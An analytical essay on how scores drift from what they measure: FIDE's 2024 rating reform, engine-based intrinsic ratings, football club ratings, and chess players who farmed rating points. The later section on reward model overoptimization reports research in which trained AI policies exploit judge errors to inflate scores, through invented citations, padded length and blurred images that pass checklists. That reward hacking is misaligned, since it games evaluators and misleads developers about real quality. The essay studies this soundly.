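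He first identified the age range in which players neither gain nor lose many points. Between 2015 and 2021, players aged 20 to 38 scored 55.2% on average, the same as their expected score. He then kept only the games from 2022 and 2023 in which both players were in that age range. Players rated below 2000 who met opponents from the next 200-point band were rated 188 to 196 points lower on average. The formula predicted that they would score 25% or 26%, but they scored 34%, which corresponds to a deficit of about 117 points. The real differences in strength were again about 40% smaller than the rating differences.

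As another check, Sonas looked for the players who scored 24% against opponents rated 2000, which is the score FIDE's table assigns to a 200-point deficit. They were rated about 1700. The players who scored 24% against that group were rated about 1390, and the next step, estimated by extrapolation, was at about 1000. The range from 2000 to 1000 therefore contained three of these steps instead of the five that FIDE's table implies.

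Sonas estimated how much compression each rating group needed. The slope was about 42% for all players and 38% with juniors and older players excluded, so age accounts for some of the apparent stretching, but not most of it. The same calculation on games from 2019 to 2021 gave 32%, so the stretching was growing.

Random errors in ratings could also make favourites score less than expected. Players near the top of a noisy list have usually had some good luck and those near the bottom some bad luck, so the real gap between them is smaller on average than the listed one. Suppose true strengths have a standard deviation of 300 points and rating errors have a standard deviation of 100. A listed lead of 200 points then represents 180 real points on average, and the favourite scores about 74%. To shrink the lead to 120 points, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 245, which is large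 for players with long records.

*Should these quantities be linear* (2023), a commentary on Sonas's first proposal, supports a division of this kind. In Sonas's chart of earlier games, every shortfall above three percentage points involves at least one player below 2000. Compressing the ratings below 2000 would have removed nearly all of the discrepancy in games from 2017 to 2019, and the small remainder is about what uncertainty in the ratings would produce. The shortfalls reach 15 points in games from 2021 to 2023. The pandemic is one likely reason, since many juniors kept improving while tournaments stopped, but the problem began earlier. Krunic (2024), in *Interview with Ken Regan*, also dates the problem below 2000 to the years before the pandemic.

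Sonas blames the formula used to set first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of newcomers entered between 1600 and 1899. Those who entered in the 1100s gained 22 points on average in their first 15 games, while those who entered above 2000 lost points. Underrated newcomers took points from the established pool and overrated ones added points to it, and the two flows roughly cancelled. After 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, where newcomers gained the most, and the flows no longer cancelled.

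The deflation also stretched the scale because underrated newcomers take points mainly from the people they play, who are mostly low-rated. Those opponents become slightly underrated and then take points from somewhat stronger players. Grandmasters seldom play anyone near the bottom, so the loss reaches them late and in small amounts. Ratings at the bottom therefore fall faster than ratings at the top, and the gap between them grows.

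### The reform of March 2024

FIDE adopted most of Sonas's proposals, and they took effect on 1 March 2024. Every player below 2000 received a single bonus of

0.4 × (2000 − rating)

so a player at 1000 gained 400 points, one at 1500 gained 200 and one at 1950 gained 20. The order of players stayed the same. About 350,000 people received points, and the nearly 70,000 rated above 2000 received none. Sonas put the total at about 70 million points, against an estimated 110 million that deflation had removed.

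Before the reform, for example, an adult rated 1900 with a K-factor of 20 lost 8.4 points by drawing with an underrated junior rated 1500. The bonus raised their ratings to 1940 and 1700, after which the adult lost about 6 points for the same draw.

FIDE also raised the rating floor from 1000 to 1400. Everyone already on the list was at or above 1400 after the bonus, so the new floor removed nobody. In Sonas's simulations, deflation returned quickly if players could still have ratings below 1400.

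In the third change, FIDE began adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to the results that determine a newcomer's first rating. A newcomer who scores two points from five games against opponents averaging 1500 would get about 1430 from those results alone. With the two draws, he has three points from seven games against an average of 1586, which gives about 1536. A newcomer who scores three out of five against opponents averaging 2200 gets about 2136 instead of 2270. Sonas describes the draws as a prior guess about a player's strength that real results then modify. He had suggested two draws against 1600-rated opponents a decade earlier, but FIDE's rating commission thought the number arbitrary.

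The last change restored the 400-point rule, under which FIDE counts any rating difference above 400 points as 400, so a favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. In 2022 FIDE had limited the rule to one game per tournament to stop grandmasters collecting easy points from amateurs. Smerdon (2023), a grandmaster and economist, wrote in a submission to FIDE that about 24,000 players had lost points as a result, and asked FIDE to restore them. Sonas found that strong favourites had profited from the old rule at first. In 2010 and 2011, players rated 2400 to 2799 scored more than 95% in games with gaps of more than 400 points. In 2022 and 2023 they scored 92.1%, and weaker favourites had never averaged above 92%.

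Sonas tested the package by compressing the January 2022 ratings and recalculating later ratings from the actual results of 2022 and 2023. The gap between the favourites' expected and actual scores shrank by about two thirds. A milder version, which would have lifted players from 1000 to 1200 instead of 1400, reduced the gap by one third. Part of the remaining error comes from players above 2000, whose ratings are also somewhat stretched but were not changed by the reform. The test favoured the proposal because Sonas had used games from the same period to justify the 40% figure. It also could not show whether the stretching would return over a decade.

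*FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, by TarjeiJS, summarises a 12-page reply to Sonas by Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter and member of FIDE's Technical Commission. Milvang accepted that the bonus would reset the deflation that had built up, but argued that deflation would return because talented juniors would keep taking rating points from established players. He also objected to the rating floor, because it separates rated from unrated players and makes ratings just above it unreliable. He wanted to remove the floor and build a permanent correction into the system. Sonas concedes the point about juniors. He calls games between two juniors the biggest weakness of the reform and mentions the Scottish rule as a possible next step.

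FIDE (2025) has since changed the 400-point rule again, and from 1 October 2025 it no longer applies to players rated 2650 or higher. A grandmaster at that level now has an expected score of 100% against an opponent rated 1900, so a win adds no rating points. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, gives Sonas's estimate of the consequences. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents below 2000, or 96.5%, which is about 12.5 points in 13 games. With a K-factor of 10, a grandmaster scoring at that rate would gain about five rating points over 13 games under the old rule, where the expected score was 12, and lose about five under the new rule, where it is 13.

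The amended rule also takes points out of the pool. The amateur is below 2650, so the cap still applies to him and his expected score is 8%. The two expected scores add up to 1.08, but the players share only one point. The effect on overall ratings must be tiny, since Sonas's sample had only about 13 such games a month. But FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, acknowledged that nobody had run simulations before the change, according to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. Macieja objected that the formula is known to underestimate the weaker player when the rating gap is very large.

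### What the lists have looked like since

The average rating has fallen since the reform. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, Ghita followed the monthly lists from March 2024 to June 2025 and found that the average fell by about one point a month. The rating needed to be in the top 1% also dropped. He concludes that deflation is continuing.

His figures do not establish this, because new entrants alone can lower an average. About 3,500 players joined the list each month. If they entered about 140 points below the average, they would lower it by one point a month in a pool of half a million, even if no established player lost points. New entrants can also lower the threshold for the top 1%. The list gained more than 50,000 names over 15 months, so the top 1% grew by about 500 people. If few of the newcomers were strong, the threshold had to fall.

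A mistake in FIDE's calculations also affected these lists. Players who fell below 1400 became unrated, and FIDE did not restore them correctly when they later met the requirements. FIDE's *Recent changes in rating calculations* (2025) explains that it reprocessed the results and announced a fix for standard and rapid ratings in August 2025, and describes the effect on other players as minor. The mistake probably can't explain the falling average, because the missing players would mostly have had low ratings and leaving them out should have raised the average.

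Changes in individual players' ratings are more informative. In an article promoting his book on the subject, *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, Ghita compares age groups between 2021 and 2025. Players under 18 still gained points after the reform, but more slowly than before, as one would expect if juniors now enter with more accurate ratings. Part of the slowdown may come from the compressed scale, on which the same improvement in strength earns fewer points. Players over 50 kept losing points, but they would in a stable system too, because their play declines.

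A better test would repeat Sonas's comparison using games played since March 2024 between players aged 20 to 38. If favourites with a 200-point lead now score close to 76%, the compression has held. If their score is sliding back towards 68%, Milvang was right. A changing mix of entrants could not cause that slide as easily as it could cause a lower average.

The same caution applies to signs of stability. Howard reports that the average rating of players above 2205 has stayed roughly constant since the early 1980s, but drift would hardly change that average. Suppose the number of players falls by the same proportion with every additional 100 points, as it roughly does at the upper end of a rating list. If everybody gained 50 points, players from just below 2205 would cross the line and pull the average back to where it was. Inflation would raise the number of players above the line, but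 so would a real increase in the number of strong players.

### Did the top ratings keep their meaning?

Game results can't reveal a shift in level that affects every player, so testing for one requires another measure of strength, such as computer analysis of moves. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth used this analysis to test whether players rated 2600 in the 1970s played at the same level as players rated 2600 in 2009.

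They collected games in which both players were within ten points of a round number such as 2500, from three periods. The chess program Rybka 3 evaluated the reasonable moves in each position, not only the move played. A statistical model then estimated how likely players of that level were to choose each move. It has two parameters. One describes how well players notice small differences in value between moves, and the other how rarely they make large mistakes. From these, Regan and colleagues calculated the average error AE that such players would make on a common set of positions, and converted it into a rating:

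intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15413 × AE

They fitted the conversion to games from 2006 to 2009. An average error of 0.0689, for instance, corresponds to a rating of about 2509. Errors are measured in pawns, but the model scales them down when one side is well ahead, because players are less careful with small differences in such positions.

If ratings had inflated, players rated 2500 in the 1970s should have played better than those rated 2500 thirty years later. The results were as follows:

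| FIDE rating | Intrinsic rating, 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2630 | 2690 |
| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |

The earliest players have higher intrinsic ratings than the latest ones at the 2600 and 2500 levels, and lower ones at 2400 and 2300. Over the four levels, the average difference between the 1970s and the late 2000s is 11 points. The individual figures are not precise enough to rule out a drift of a few dozen points at one level. Players rated 2000 in 2006 to 2009 get an intrinsic rating of 1909, even though the formula comes from that period. But the table makes inflation of 100 points or more unlikely.

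A simpler analysis of whole tournaments supports this. Regan and colleagues averaged the players' errors by year for events of similar strength, omitting the first eight moves, repeated positions and games that were already decided. Errors did not grow in events with average ratings from 2500 to 2749. They shrank in the strongest events, which points to slight deflation since 1990.

Players now memorise long, computer-checked openings, and leaving out the first eight moves does not remove all of this preparation. A modern 2700 player might therefore look better than one from 1980 without being a better thinker. Regan and colleagues reply that they measure the quality of the moves played, whatever their source. This is a reasonable basis for a rating, since memorised moves win games too, but it means the conclusion applies only to the standard of play.

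Ratings at the top clearly inflated in the rank sense. Anatoly Karpov led the list in 1981 with 2695, and Regan and colleagues later counted 45 players at 2700 or above. They attribute the increase to more players and better play. Howard counts 35 players above 2700 on the July 2026 list of about 560,000.

These findings and Sonas's mostly concern different things. Regan and colleagues studied the level of ratings above 2300 up to 2009, while Sonas's main result is about the spread of ratings between 1000 and 2000 since then. Regan and colleagues had no ratings from the 1970s in that lower range to compare, because the high rating floor kept players of that strength off the list. FIDE ratings could easily have kept their meaning at 2500 for thirty years and then become stretched at the lower end after the list opened to beginners.

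The two accounts conflict on players rated above 2200 after 2010. Sonas thinks deflation has reached them. Every January list since 2010 has had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, although the number of weaker players has grown enormously. He argues that some of the many children who joined should have become masters by now, and that falling ratings have hidden their progress.

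Regan and colleagues had forecast a plateau in the number of players rated above 2203 for a reason other than deflation, so the later plateau does not prove deflation. They fitted a logistic growth curve, which biologists use for animals on an island with limited food, to the number of these players. The curve matched the growth up to then without assuming any inflation. It levelled off at about 22,250, and the actual number was already near 21,000 when they made the forecast.

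A logistic curve of this kind levels off but does not fall. But the number of players above 2200 has fallen every January since 2018, to 20,088 in 2024, and the number above 2600 fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023. This supports Sonas, though not conclusively, because fewer strong players may have taken up serious chess and the pandemic interrupted many careers. Howard writes that computer analysis shows a 2700 player today is equivalent to one in 1971, which would be evidence against deflation at the very top, but he gives no figures. Intrinsic ratings for games from the 2020s, at every level from 2200 upwards, could settle the question.

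### Points that leagues and knockout rules create

Football clubs are never juniors or beginners, as chess players can be, but they do enter and leave leagues. Most matches are within a national league, where one club gains almost exactly the rating points that the other loses. The league's overall rating level therefore depends on a few international matches and on the points that clubs carry in and out between seasons. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, studied this with about 1.2 million club matches from 252 leagues. Only 2.8% of the matches were in continental or intercontinental competitions.

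Clubs often become stronger after promotion, because their budgets grow, and weaker after relegation. An earlier version of the model therefore added points to promoted clubs and subtracted points from relegated ones, with amounts estimated separately for each league. For some leagues the estimated bonus was larger than the deduction. Suppose three clubs are promoted and gain 60 points each, while three are relegated and lose 40 each. The country's two divisions together then gain 60 points every summer. After 25 seasons they have gained 1,500 points, or nearly 38 for each of 40 clubs. This inflation would not show in domestic results, but the clubs would do worse than predicted in international competitions, as clubs from the overrated leagues did in that version.

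The repair was to use one amount, about 38 points on average, for both directions within a country. The transfers now cancel if equal numbers of clubs go up and down. A club that arrives from outside the data, usually from the third division, starts at the average rating of the clubs that have just left the league, plus 90 points. The 90 points are added because clubs that leave a league have often had bad luck or a temporary collapse, so their ratings understate the strength of their replacements. With this starting value, newcomers score within 0.006 points per match of the forecast in their first season.

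FIFA's ranking of national teams creates points more directly. It uses an Elo-type formula, but Shelopugin and Sirotkin note that it scores a penalty shoot-out as 0.75 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser. These scores sum to 1.25, while the expected scores sum to 1, so every shoot-out adds points to the ranking. These points go to teams that regularly reach the knockout rounds. FIFA also lets teams that lose in the knockout rounds of major tournaments keep their points, so the winner's gain has no matching loss.

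To keep the total number of rating points constant, Shelopugin and Sirotkin tried deducting from a league's remaining clubs the 90 points that each newcomer received. This made forecasts worse for newcomers, relegated clubs and international matches. When a league plays enough matches abroad, those results already correct its level, and a further deduction distorts it. The researchers therefore kept the small surplus and accepted slight inflation in isolated leagues, whose levels are uncertain anyway.

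## Rising scores under a fixed reward model

When developers train a policy against a frozen reward model, the average reward score usually rises. The answers often improve at first too, but later they may stop improving or get worse while the score keeps climbing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which a higher reward score goes with lower true quality. A chart of such a run resembles a rating list on which everybody gains points and nobody plays better, and one can argue that the two are the same thing:

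1. Inflation is a rise in a number without a matching rise in what it measures.
2. During overoptimization, the average reward score rises and the quality of the answers does not.
3. Overoptimization is therefore inflation.

The argument is valid, and experiments support the second premise. The first premise is the weak point because it is broader than the definition of inflation that applies to chess. Chess ratings inflate when players of the same strength get higher ratings than before, for example because overrated newcomers have brought points into the pool. A frozen reward model has no shared pool of points, so an answer that scored 2.1 on the first day of training would still score 2.1 on the last. The average rises because the policy writes different answers. Some are better, and some score higher than they should because of errors in the reward model.

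### Selecting favourable errors

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 16 scores averages about 2.5. Because quality and error have the same variance, the selected answer has an average quality of about 1.25, and the other 1.25 points are error.

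Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If quality and error are normal and independent, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

m_q + (s − m_q − m_e) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where m_q and m_e are the means of quality and error, and V_q and V_e are their variances. With equal variances the fraction is ½. The same fraction explains why random errors in chess ratings can turn a listed lead of 200 points into a real lead of 180.

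Selection of this kind never makes the answers worse. The fraction is positive, so expected quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. A developer who knew both variances could remove the exaggeration by halving every score. Gao and colleagues conclude that quality declines only when there are errors of another kind.

Suppose one answer in a thousand also has a fault, such as an invented citation that looks real, that adds 10 points to its score without improving its quality. The fault rarely appears in a group of 16 answers, but it appears 63% of the time in a group of 1,000, and when it does, an answer with the fault nearly always gets the highest score.

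| Answers to choose from | Score, random errors only | Quality, random errors only | Score, with the rare fault | Quality, with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

With the rare fault, going from 100 answers to 1,000 doubles the score and lowers the quality by about 40%. Gao and colleagues give answer length as a more realistic example. If longer answers were better throughout the comparison data, a reward model may give longer answers higher scores even when they are longer than readers want.

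In these examples, selection does not change the average quality of answers with a given score. With random errors only, answers that score 2.5 have an average quality of 1.25, whether each was the only one drawn or the best of 16. With the rare fault, answers that score 10 were no better than average even before selection. The same is true of the optimal policy under KL-penalized training. Its formula preserves the relative probabilities of any two answers to the same prompt with equal scores, so the average quality at each score stays the same. Training moves the policy into a range of scores that it seldom reached before, where the scores may already have been wrong.

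Real training does not reach this optimum exactly. An update to the network changes the probabilities of many similar answers at once, and the policy may learn an easy trick, such as writing more, sooner than it learns an equally rewarded improvement in substance. Answers that score 3, for example, may then be worse on average at the end of training than at the start, even though the reward model has not changed. This is drift in the same sense as in chess. A case of overoptimization is therefore also inflation only if answers with the same score are worse late in training than early on.

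### The gold reward model

Measuring the decline with human judges would take many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as the true quality. This model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised answers against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

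They optimised by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and separately by reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. They measured each method's distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

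The gain in gold score over the initial policy followed two simple curves:

best of n: d × (g − h × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (g − h × ln d)

Here g and h are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. A larger g makes the early gain larger, and a larger h makes the gain fade sooner. The first curve peaks at d = g/(2h) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(g/h − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using groups of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for groups of up to 60,000.

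Early on, the proxy score starts to rise faster than the gold score. Later the gold score peaks and declines, while the proxy score keeps growing roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the early gap to the selection of random errors, and most of the later decline to answers unlike those in the comparison data. Larger proxies had a smaller h, so the decline began later. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

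Scores on single prompts are much less orderly than the averages. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest out of 10 candidate answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it ranked a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it ranked an answer about a pothole highest, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

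At the same distance from the initial policy, runs with a KL penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no higher. The same gold score therefore went with different average proxy scores, depending on whether training included the penalty. This is some evidence that the meaning of the average score drifted. It does not show that individual answers with equal scores differed in quality, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

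The gold model also makes the experiment simpler than real training. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, and its scores are consistent, unlike those of human judges. The experiment leaves out any mismatch between what judges choose and what people want.

### Experiments since then

A similar rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimization and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a peak than for the exact formula.

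Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its answers varied, could prevent overoptimization in place of a KL penalty. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries. The runs with a KL penalty stayed stable. With the entropy bonus, all three models overoptimized at the learning rate that had worked with the penalty, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did so at a twentieth of that rate. This fits the selection account, since a KL penalty keeps the policy close to familiar answers and an entropy bonus does not. They ran each setting only once, so the odd behaviour of the 2.8-billion-parameter model may be due to chance.

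Many developers now use a language model as the judge, giving it instructions instead of training it on comparisons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the gold-model design with such judges, using the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. Policies trained against smaller judges that did not reason before scoring earned high rewards from those judges, but the gold judge's scores showed that the policies were exploiting the smaller judges' errors. Giving the smaller judges a list of criteria written by the gold judge did not solve the problem.

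The gap between reward and truth does not always grow, however. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with known answers. They hid the answers from the judge, a frozen model with 26 billion parameters that estimated the probability that each solution was correct. They had calibrated these estimates on 1,024 labelled solutions by other models, so that about 80% of the solutions rated 0.8 should be right. They then used the known answers to measure the gap at every step.

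Over 100 steps and 25,600 solutions, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct solutions, so the judge's scale was slightly too low but did not drift. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random.

Calibration may explain part of this result. If, for each kind of problem, 80% of the solutions rated 0.8 are right, selecting highly rated solutions does not in itself create a gap between ratings and accuracy. But the design also differed from that of Gao and colleagues in ways that make overoptimization less likely. The judge was 15 times as large as the policy, whereas the proxies in the earlier experiment were at most two and a half times as large as the smaller policy. The judge's reward could not exceed 1, while a Bradley-Terry score has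 no upper limit. The run lasted only 100 steps, and a longer one might have exposed more errors. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only one policy per reward, and they work for the company that built the judge.

The same judge was less accurate on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the initial model had mostly failed. The judge gave the solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of items changes but the rule for scoring them does not. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong solutions throughout training, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the error.

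The offset of 0.11 would cancel in GRPO if it were the same for every solution. A smaller margin between the rewards for right and wrong solutions did more harm. In this experiment, the reward also included partial credit for correct steps. Correct solutions received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 from the answer key. After training, the policy scored 74.1% on the test, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, a difference small enough to be chance.

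### A judge whose verdicts changed

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe a case that looks more like drift in the judge. They trained an image model to show a person wearing a different garment. In one version, GPT-5-mini wrote a checklist of 18 to 30 criteria for each pair of pictures, then marked every generated image as passing or failing each criterion. The share of failed criteria was 11% in the first five steps, 14% in steps 6 to 19, and 3% around step 40, when the reward peaked. It then rose to 15% at step 60 and 19% by the end of the run.

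Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the same judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality, but their own figures suggest that at least part of the change came from the images getting worse. They had the stronger GPT-5 count errors in the images, weighted by severity. For the policy trained on checklists, the count rose from 5.06 at step 40 to between 5.5 and 5.6 at step 60, depending on the type of garment picture. A perfectly stable judge would also have failed more criteria on these worse images.

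Random inconsistency is another possible explanation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a language model judge under identical conditions and found that 21.2% of its outcomes for individual prompts changed. Single verdicts are therefore unreliable, but such changes should largely average out over the thousands of verdicts behind each failure rate, so they could hardly raise it from 3% to 19%. Differences between the checklists might matter more, since each pair of pictures had its own checklist and a few training steps cover only a small number of pairs. To find out whether the judge had changed, one would save images from several stages of training and judge them all again with the same checklists.

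A judge that developers use through a company's online service may also change, since, as Ikezogwo and colleagues point out, the provider could alter the model without telling its users. The same answer could then get a different score from one week to the next. With fixed weights, its score could differ only through random variation.

The policy also exploited ordinary errors. Images from the checklist version had blurred fabric and faded patterns, probably because smooth surfaces contain fewer visible mistakes and so pass more criteria. In one example, 19 of the 37 checklist items covered general defects such as ghosting, and every candidate passed them. These items raised all the scores without helping to separate good images from bad ones.

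*Autorubric* (2026) reports a similar pattern with text. Scores from a checklist judge rose for the first three passes through the training data and then fell. A developer can see that something is wrong when the training judge's own score falls, but overoptimization is harder to notice because the score keeps rising.

| | Gao and colleagues | Agnihotri and Kapoor | Ikezogwo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
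| Task | following general instructions | mathematics problems | pictures of people in new garments |
| Judge used in training | small reward models fitted to comparisons | large frozen model with calibrated probabilities | GPT-5-mini with a checklist |
| Standard of truth | larger reward model | answer key | error counts by GPT-5 |
| Course of the training reward | kept rising | rose with accuracy | rose, then fell |
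| Course of quality | rose, then fell | rose | rose, then fell |

### Chess players who pursued the number

Some chess players have also raised their ratings by exploiting the system. The best-known case is Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence for murder in a Virginia prison. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* traces his ratings through the annual lists of the United States Chess Federation. His rating was 1873 in 1977 and 2234 in 1994, when his prison began a new series of rated tournaments. Over the next five years he played 3,174 games in 699 of these tournaments. By the end of 1996 his rating was 2712, one of the highest in the country and enough to qualify for the national championship. Outside players who had met him in the prison thought he played at about 1700.

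Bloodgood had been the rating statistician of the Virginia Chess Federation and knew how the system worked. His critics accused him of arranging for new prisoners to beat others who lost on purpose. The newcomers would then enter the list with high ratings, and Bloodgood could take their points by beating them. He denied this and said he won because he was stronger than the opponents available to him. He had also warned the federation that ratings could inflate in a closed pool. The federation investigated, did not invite him to the championship and later changed its rules.

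Small gains in each game were enough to produce his rise. Even if only half of the 3,174 games took place by the end of 1996, he gained an average of just 0.3 points a game to rise 478 points. A player with a K-factor of 10 gains about half a point by beating somebody rated 500 points lower. As long as newcomers keep bringing points into the prison and the same man keeps winning them, his rating can climb even if his play doesn't improve.

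Grandmasters found they could legally collect rating points by beating much weaker players. The 400-point rule capped expected scores at 92%, so a grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 gained at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent. Friedel reports that Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster rated above 2800, gained nine points in 2025 from 11 wins in two state events, against players rated as low as 1800. FIDE ended the rule for players rated above 2650 within weeks, and its chief executive called the practice "farming".

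Reward training is more like the deliberate exploitation of rating errors than like ordinary deflation. In ordinary deflation, an underrated junior takes points from whoever she happens to play, and neither player chose the game because her rating was wrong. Bloodgood, if the accusation is true, and the grandmasters who entered weak tournaments for the points looked for games in which the formula erred in their favour. An optimiser similarly pushes a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, without any intention on the policy's part.

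A check on averages can miss errors of this kind. In the games from 2022 and 2023 that Sonas examined, the 92% cap was almost exactly right on average for players rated 2400 to 2799, but it was wrong for Nakamura, who won all 11 of his games. Sonas told Friedel that players above 2800 had hardly ever faced opponents about 800 points weaker, so there was very little data on such games. Likewise, a reward model can predict the verdicts on ordinary answers well but be wrong about answers the initial policy almost never wrote. Disagreement among several reward models can sometimes reveal such answers.

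Sonas points to a weakness in FIDE's fix, the abrupt change at 2650 points. A grandmaster rated exactly 2650 still gains points from a typical result against much weaker players, while one rated 2651 loses points for the same result. He suggested that a cap at 500 or 600 points might have been better. The expected score would then be at most 96% or 98%, closer to what strong grandmasters actually score, and a perfect result would still earn points.

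The two cases are less alike in how inflated scores can be corrected. Bloodgood's points came from other players, and he could have lost them to opponents from outside. If he played at the level of 1700, he would have scored about half a point per game against outsiders of that rating, while his expected score under the rating formula was 0.997. With a K-factor of 10, he would have lost about five rating points a game. Some outsiders did play in the prison, but his rating was still 2639 when he died in 2001, so there were evidently too few such games to bring it down. Training against a frozen reward model has no equivalent of these games to correct an inflated score.

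## How scores depend on who is compared with whom

Bloodgood's rating of 2712 came from a nearly closed group of opponents. If visitors judged his strength correctly, the same play in an ordinary club would have earned him about 1700. Pool dependence means that a competitor of the same strength would get a different score if compared with other opponents.

Pool dependence can exist without drift, as when equally strong players in two countries are rated 100 points apart for thirty years. It causes drift when the pool changes, for instance when a developer refits a reward model to a newer policy's answers.

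Pool dependence has two causes. First, two groups may have played each other so rarely that the results barely determine the gap between their scores. More games between the groups would fix this. Second, there may be no set of scores that reproduces the true win probabilities, in which case the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs met, and adding games with the same mix of pairings does not help.

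### Equal ratings in different countries

In 2025, more than 80% of FIDE-rated games were between players of the same national federation, according to Ghita. These games only show how players compare with others in their own federation. He therefore took nearly 200,000 classical games between players from different federations and measured how far each federation's players scored above or below what their ratings predicted. He gave the most weight to games between evenly rated players. Because the opponents' ratings might also be inaccurate, he adjusted each federation's figure for those of its opponents, and repeated this until the figures stabilized.

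Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings, Chinese players 100 and Uzbek players 96. Swiss and Austrian players performed 64 points below theirs. On these figures, a Vietnamese player would score about 72% against an Austrian with the same rating.

The estimates describe people who play abroad, who may not be typical of their federations. Ambitious juniors often improve faster than their ratings rise, so a country that sends many of them to foreign tournaments will look underrated even if its domestic ratings are at the right level. Repeating the calculation for players aged 20 to 38, the group that Sonas found to be stable, would help show whether a country's ratings are too low or it just sends many improving juniors abroad. In an earlier article, Ghita described a thought experiment in which a Danish and a Sri Lankan player are both rated 1800, but one beats the other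 nine times in ten. That would take a gap in strength of 382 points, more than twice the gap between Vietnam and Austria.

The mismatch also affects countries where players from the different pools meet. A Serbian's rating, for example, depends partly on which foreign players travel to Serbia. Serbian players score almost as expected against Germans, but they perform 101 points below expectation against Indians and 171 below against Mongolians. Ghita explains that visa-free entry and low travel costs bring many underrated Asian players to Serbia, where they gain rating points.

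Experts disagree about why ratings in some federations lag. Smerdon, whom Ghita quotes, blames the cost of submitting tournaments to FIDE, which is harder for poorer federations to afford. Ghita thinks the number of active juniors matters more. In Krunic's *Will it become fair enough?* (2024), Regan says that India has two problems, isolation and a large share of young players, but that he had the moves from too few Indian events to measure the effect directly.

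### How slowly a gap closes

*Seven Degrees of Separation* (Bodek, 2019), a student research project, traces the idea of weakly linked groups to a 1999 paper by Glickman and Jones. They suggested that ratings are more accurate when fewer steps separate the competitors. If groups seldom play each other, people of equal ability can get different ratings depending on their usual opponents. Mathematicians later proved that Elo ratings converge to true strength in a densely connected pool, but noted that convergence could fail if players only face opponents in a local part of the pool.

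A rough calculation shows that the correction can take years. Suppose two federations have 10,000 players each, and everyone in one is underrated by 100 points relative to the other. When players from the two federations with equal ratings meet, the underrated one scores 64% on average instead of 50%. With a K-factor of 20, each game moves an average of 2.8 points to the underrated player at first, and less as the gap shrinks. Halving the gap takes about 12 foreign games per player, even if the points spread evenly within each federation. Somebody who plays 30 games a year, six of them against foreigners, needs two years to play that many, and more underrated juniors may join in the meantime.

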